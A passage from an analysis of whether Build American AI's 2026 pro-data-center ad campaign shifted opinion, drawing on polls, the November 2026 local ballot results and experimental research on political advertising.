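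A state poll would be better, but it would need a very large sample. If about 70% of people opposed data centers before the ads and the campaign lowered that by one percentage point, a pollster would have to interview roughly 33,000 people before the campaign and another 33,000 after it to have a good chance of detecting the change. Marquette interviewed 818 registered voters in October. Even a clear change would not prove that Build American AI caused it, because candidates, unions and the Data Center Coalition were advertising at the same time.

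The ballot measures of 3 November were an even clearer defeat for the industry than the polls. CNBC counted 41 local measures in 10 states, as quoted in *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (Political Wire, 2026). *Data centres lost 40 of 41 US ballot votes* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the industry lost all but one. The exception was Harwood, North Dakota. *Voters across the country reject data centers* (Times Republican, 2026) gives a lower figure, citing a tracking website that counted 33 restrictions passed or leading late on election night. Votes were still coming in, and the website may have counted measures differently.

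Some of the measures in Illinois were advisory questions rather than bans. *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message* (Betz, 2026) identified energy bills, land use and local control as voters' main concerns.

The industry lost all 21 measures in Ohio, where the group was advertising heavily, and 19 of the 20 elsewhere. These results rule out a dramatic success but provide almost no evidence about whether the ads had a small effect. If the ads had reduced the vote for a ban from 82% to 80%, the ban would still have passed. People in these towns had also probably heard far more about data centers than most of the ads' audience.

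The best test would compare vote margins, rather than pass-or-fail results, in similar towns that saw different amounts of the group's advertising. Even this could make an effective campaign look harmful, because the group may have bought more ads where opposition was already strong.

### What experiments on political ads suggest

Randomized experiments avoid that problem and usually find small effects. *The small effects of political advertising are small regardless of context, message, sender, or receiver* (Coppock, Hill and Vavreck, 2020) reports 59 experiments conducted during the 2016 presidential campaign, with 34,000 people and 49 real ads. Participants were randomly assigned to watch campaign ads or an unrelated commercial, then answered questions about the candidates. On average, an ad moved people's opinion of a candidate by about 0.05 points on a five-point scale and their choice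 of candidate by about 0.7 percentage points. The effects were similarly small for attack ads and positive ones, and for Democrats, Republicans and independents.

Kalla and Broockman (2018), in *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections*, combined 49 field experiments, nine of them their own. Campaigns contacted randomly chosen voters, mostly by mail, by phone or at the door, and researchers compared these voters with others who were not contacted. The average effect on whom people voted for in a general election was zero. Campaigns sometimes persuaded people months before election day, but the effect faded before they voted.

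These results apply only partly to data center ads. Most voters have a party and already know which candidate they prefer, whereas opinion on data centers was changing quickly. In Wisconsin, the share who thought the costs outweighed the benefits had risen by 23 points in ten months. Kalla and Broockman also found that campaigns could persuade people in primaries and on ballot measures, where party labels help voters less. An issue ad about data centers is more like a ballot measure campaign than a presidential ad, so Build American AI may have had a better chance than the main results suggest.

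But people were becoming more hostile, and the group was heavily outspent. Coppock and his colleagues also measured opinions soon after people had watched an ad from start to finish, whereas many viewers at home look at their phones during commercials. Repeated viewing might make up for some of this, though it might also annoy people. For example, an effect of 0.7 points would have lowered Wisconsin's 78% to about 77%, a change too small for Marquette's poll to detect.

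The timing of the ads may have mattered too. *How Large and Long-lasting Are the Persuasive Effects of Televised Campaign Ads?* (Gerber, Gimpel, Green and Shaw, 2011) reports an experiment that randomized when and how heavily a Texas governor's campaign advertised in different media markets. The ads had a strong effect at first, but most of it disappeared within about a week. Build American AI's last recorded Ohio ads ran 13 days before the election. If their effect faded as fast, little of it would have been left on election day.

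The Texas design would also have been the best way to test this campaign. The group could have randomly chosen which media markets got its ads first, then polled people in all of them. It may have done such research privately, since it had listed research as a planned expense, but it has not published any results.

### After the election

No public statement by Build American AI about how its campaign performed has surfaced. Its rival Public First called the election "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts", according to Stan, but was referring to the industry's candidates, not the data center ads. Leading the Future finished the election with just over $20 million.

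The group's last known plan, which it gave Axios in August, is to expand the campaign for the 2027 state sessions. It has not publicly named the next states or the bills it will support or oppose. It can probably afford to continue, although its spending beyond the television orders is unknown.

Kansas, Ohio and Wisconsin will all have new Democratic governors in 2027, and their legislatures may take up the moratoriums and tax breaks that candidates argued about in 2026. Build American AI's list of 500,000 supporters may be more useful in these debates than it was in the election, because a few hundred calls can matter to a state legislator who rarely gets any. The group could also win without making data centers popular, if legislators charged the centers more instead of stopping them.
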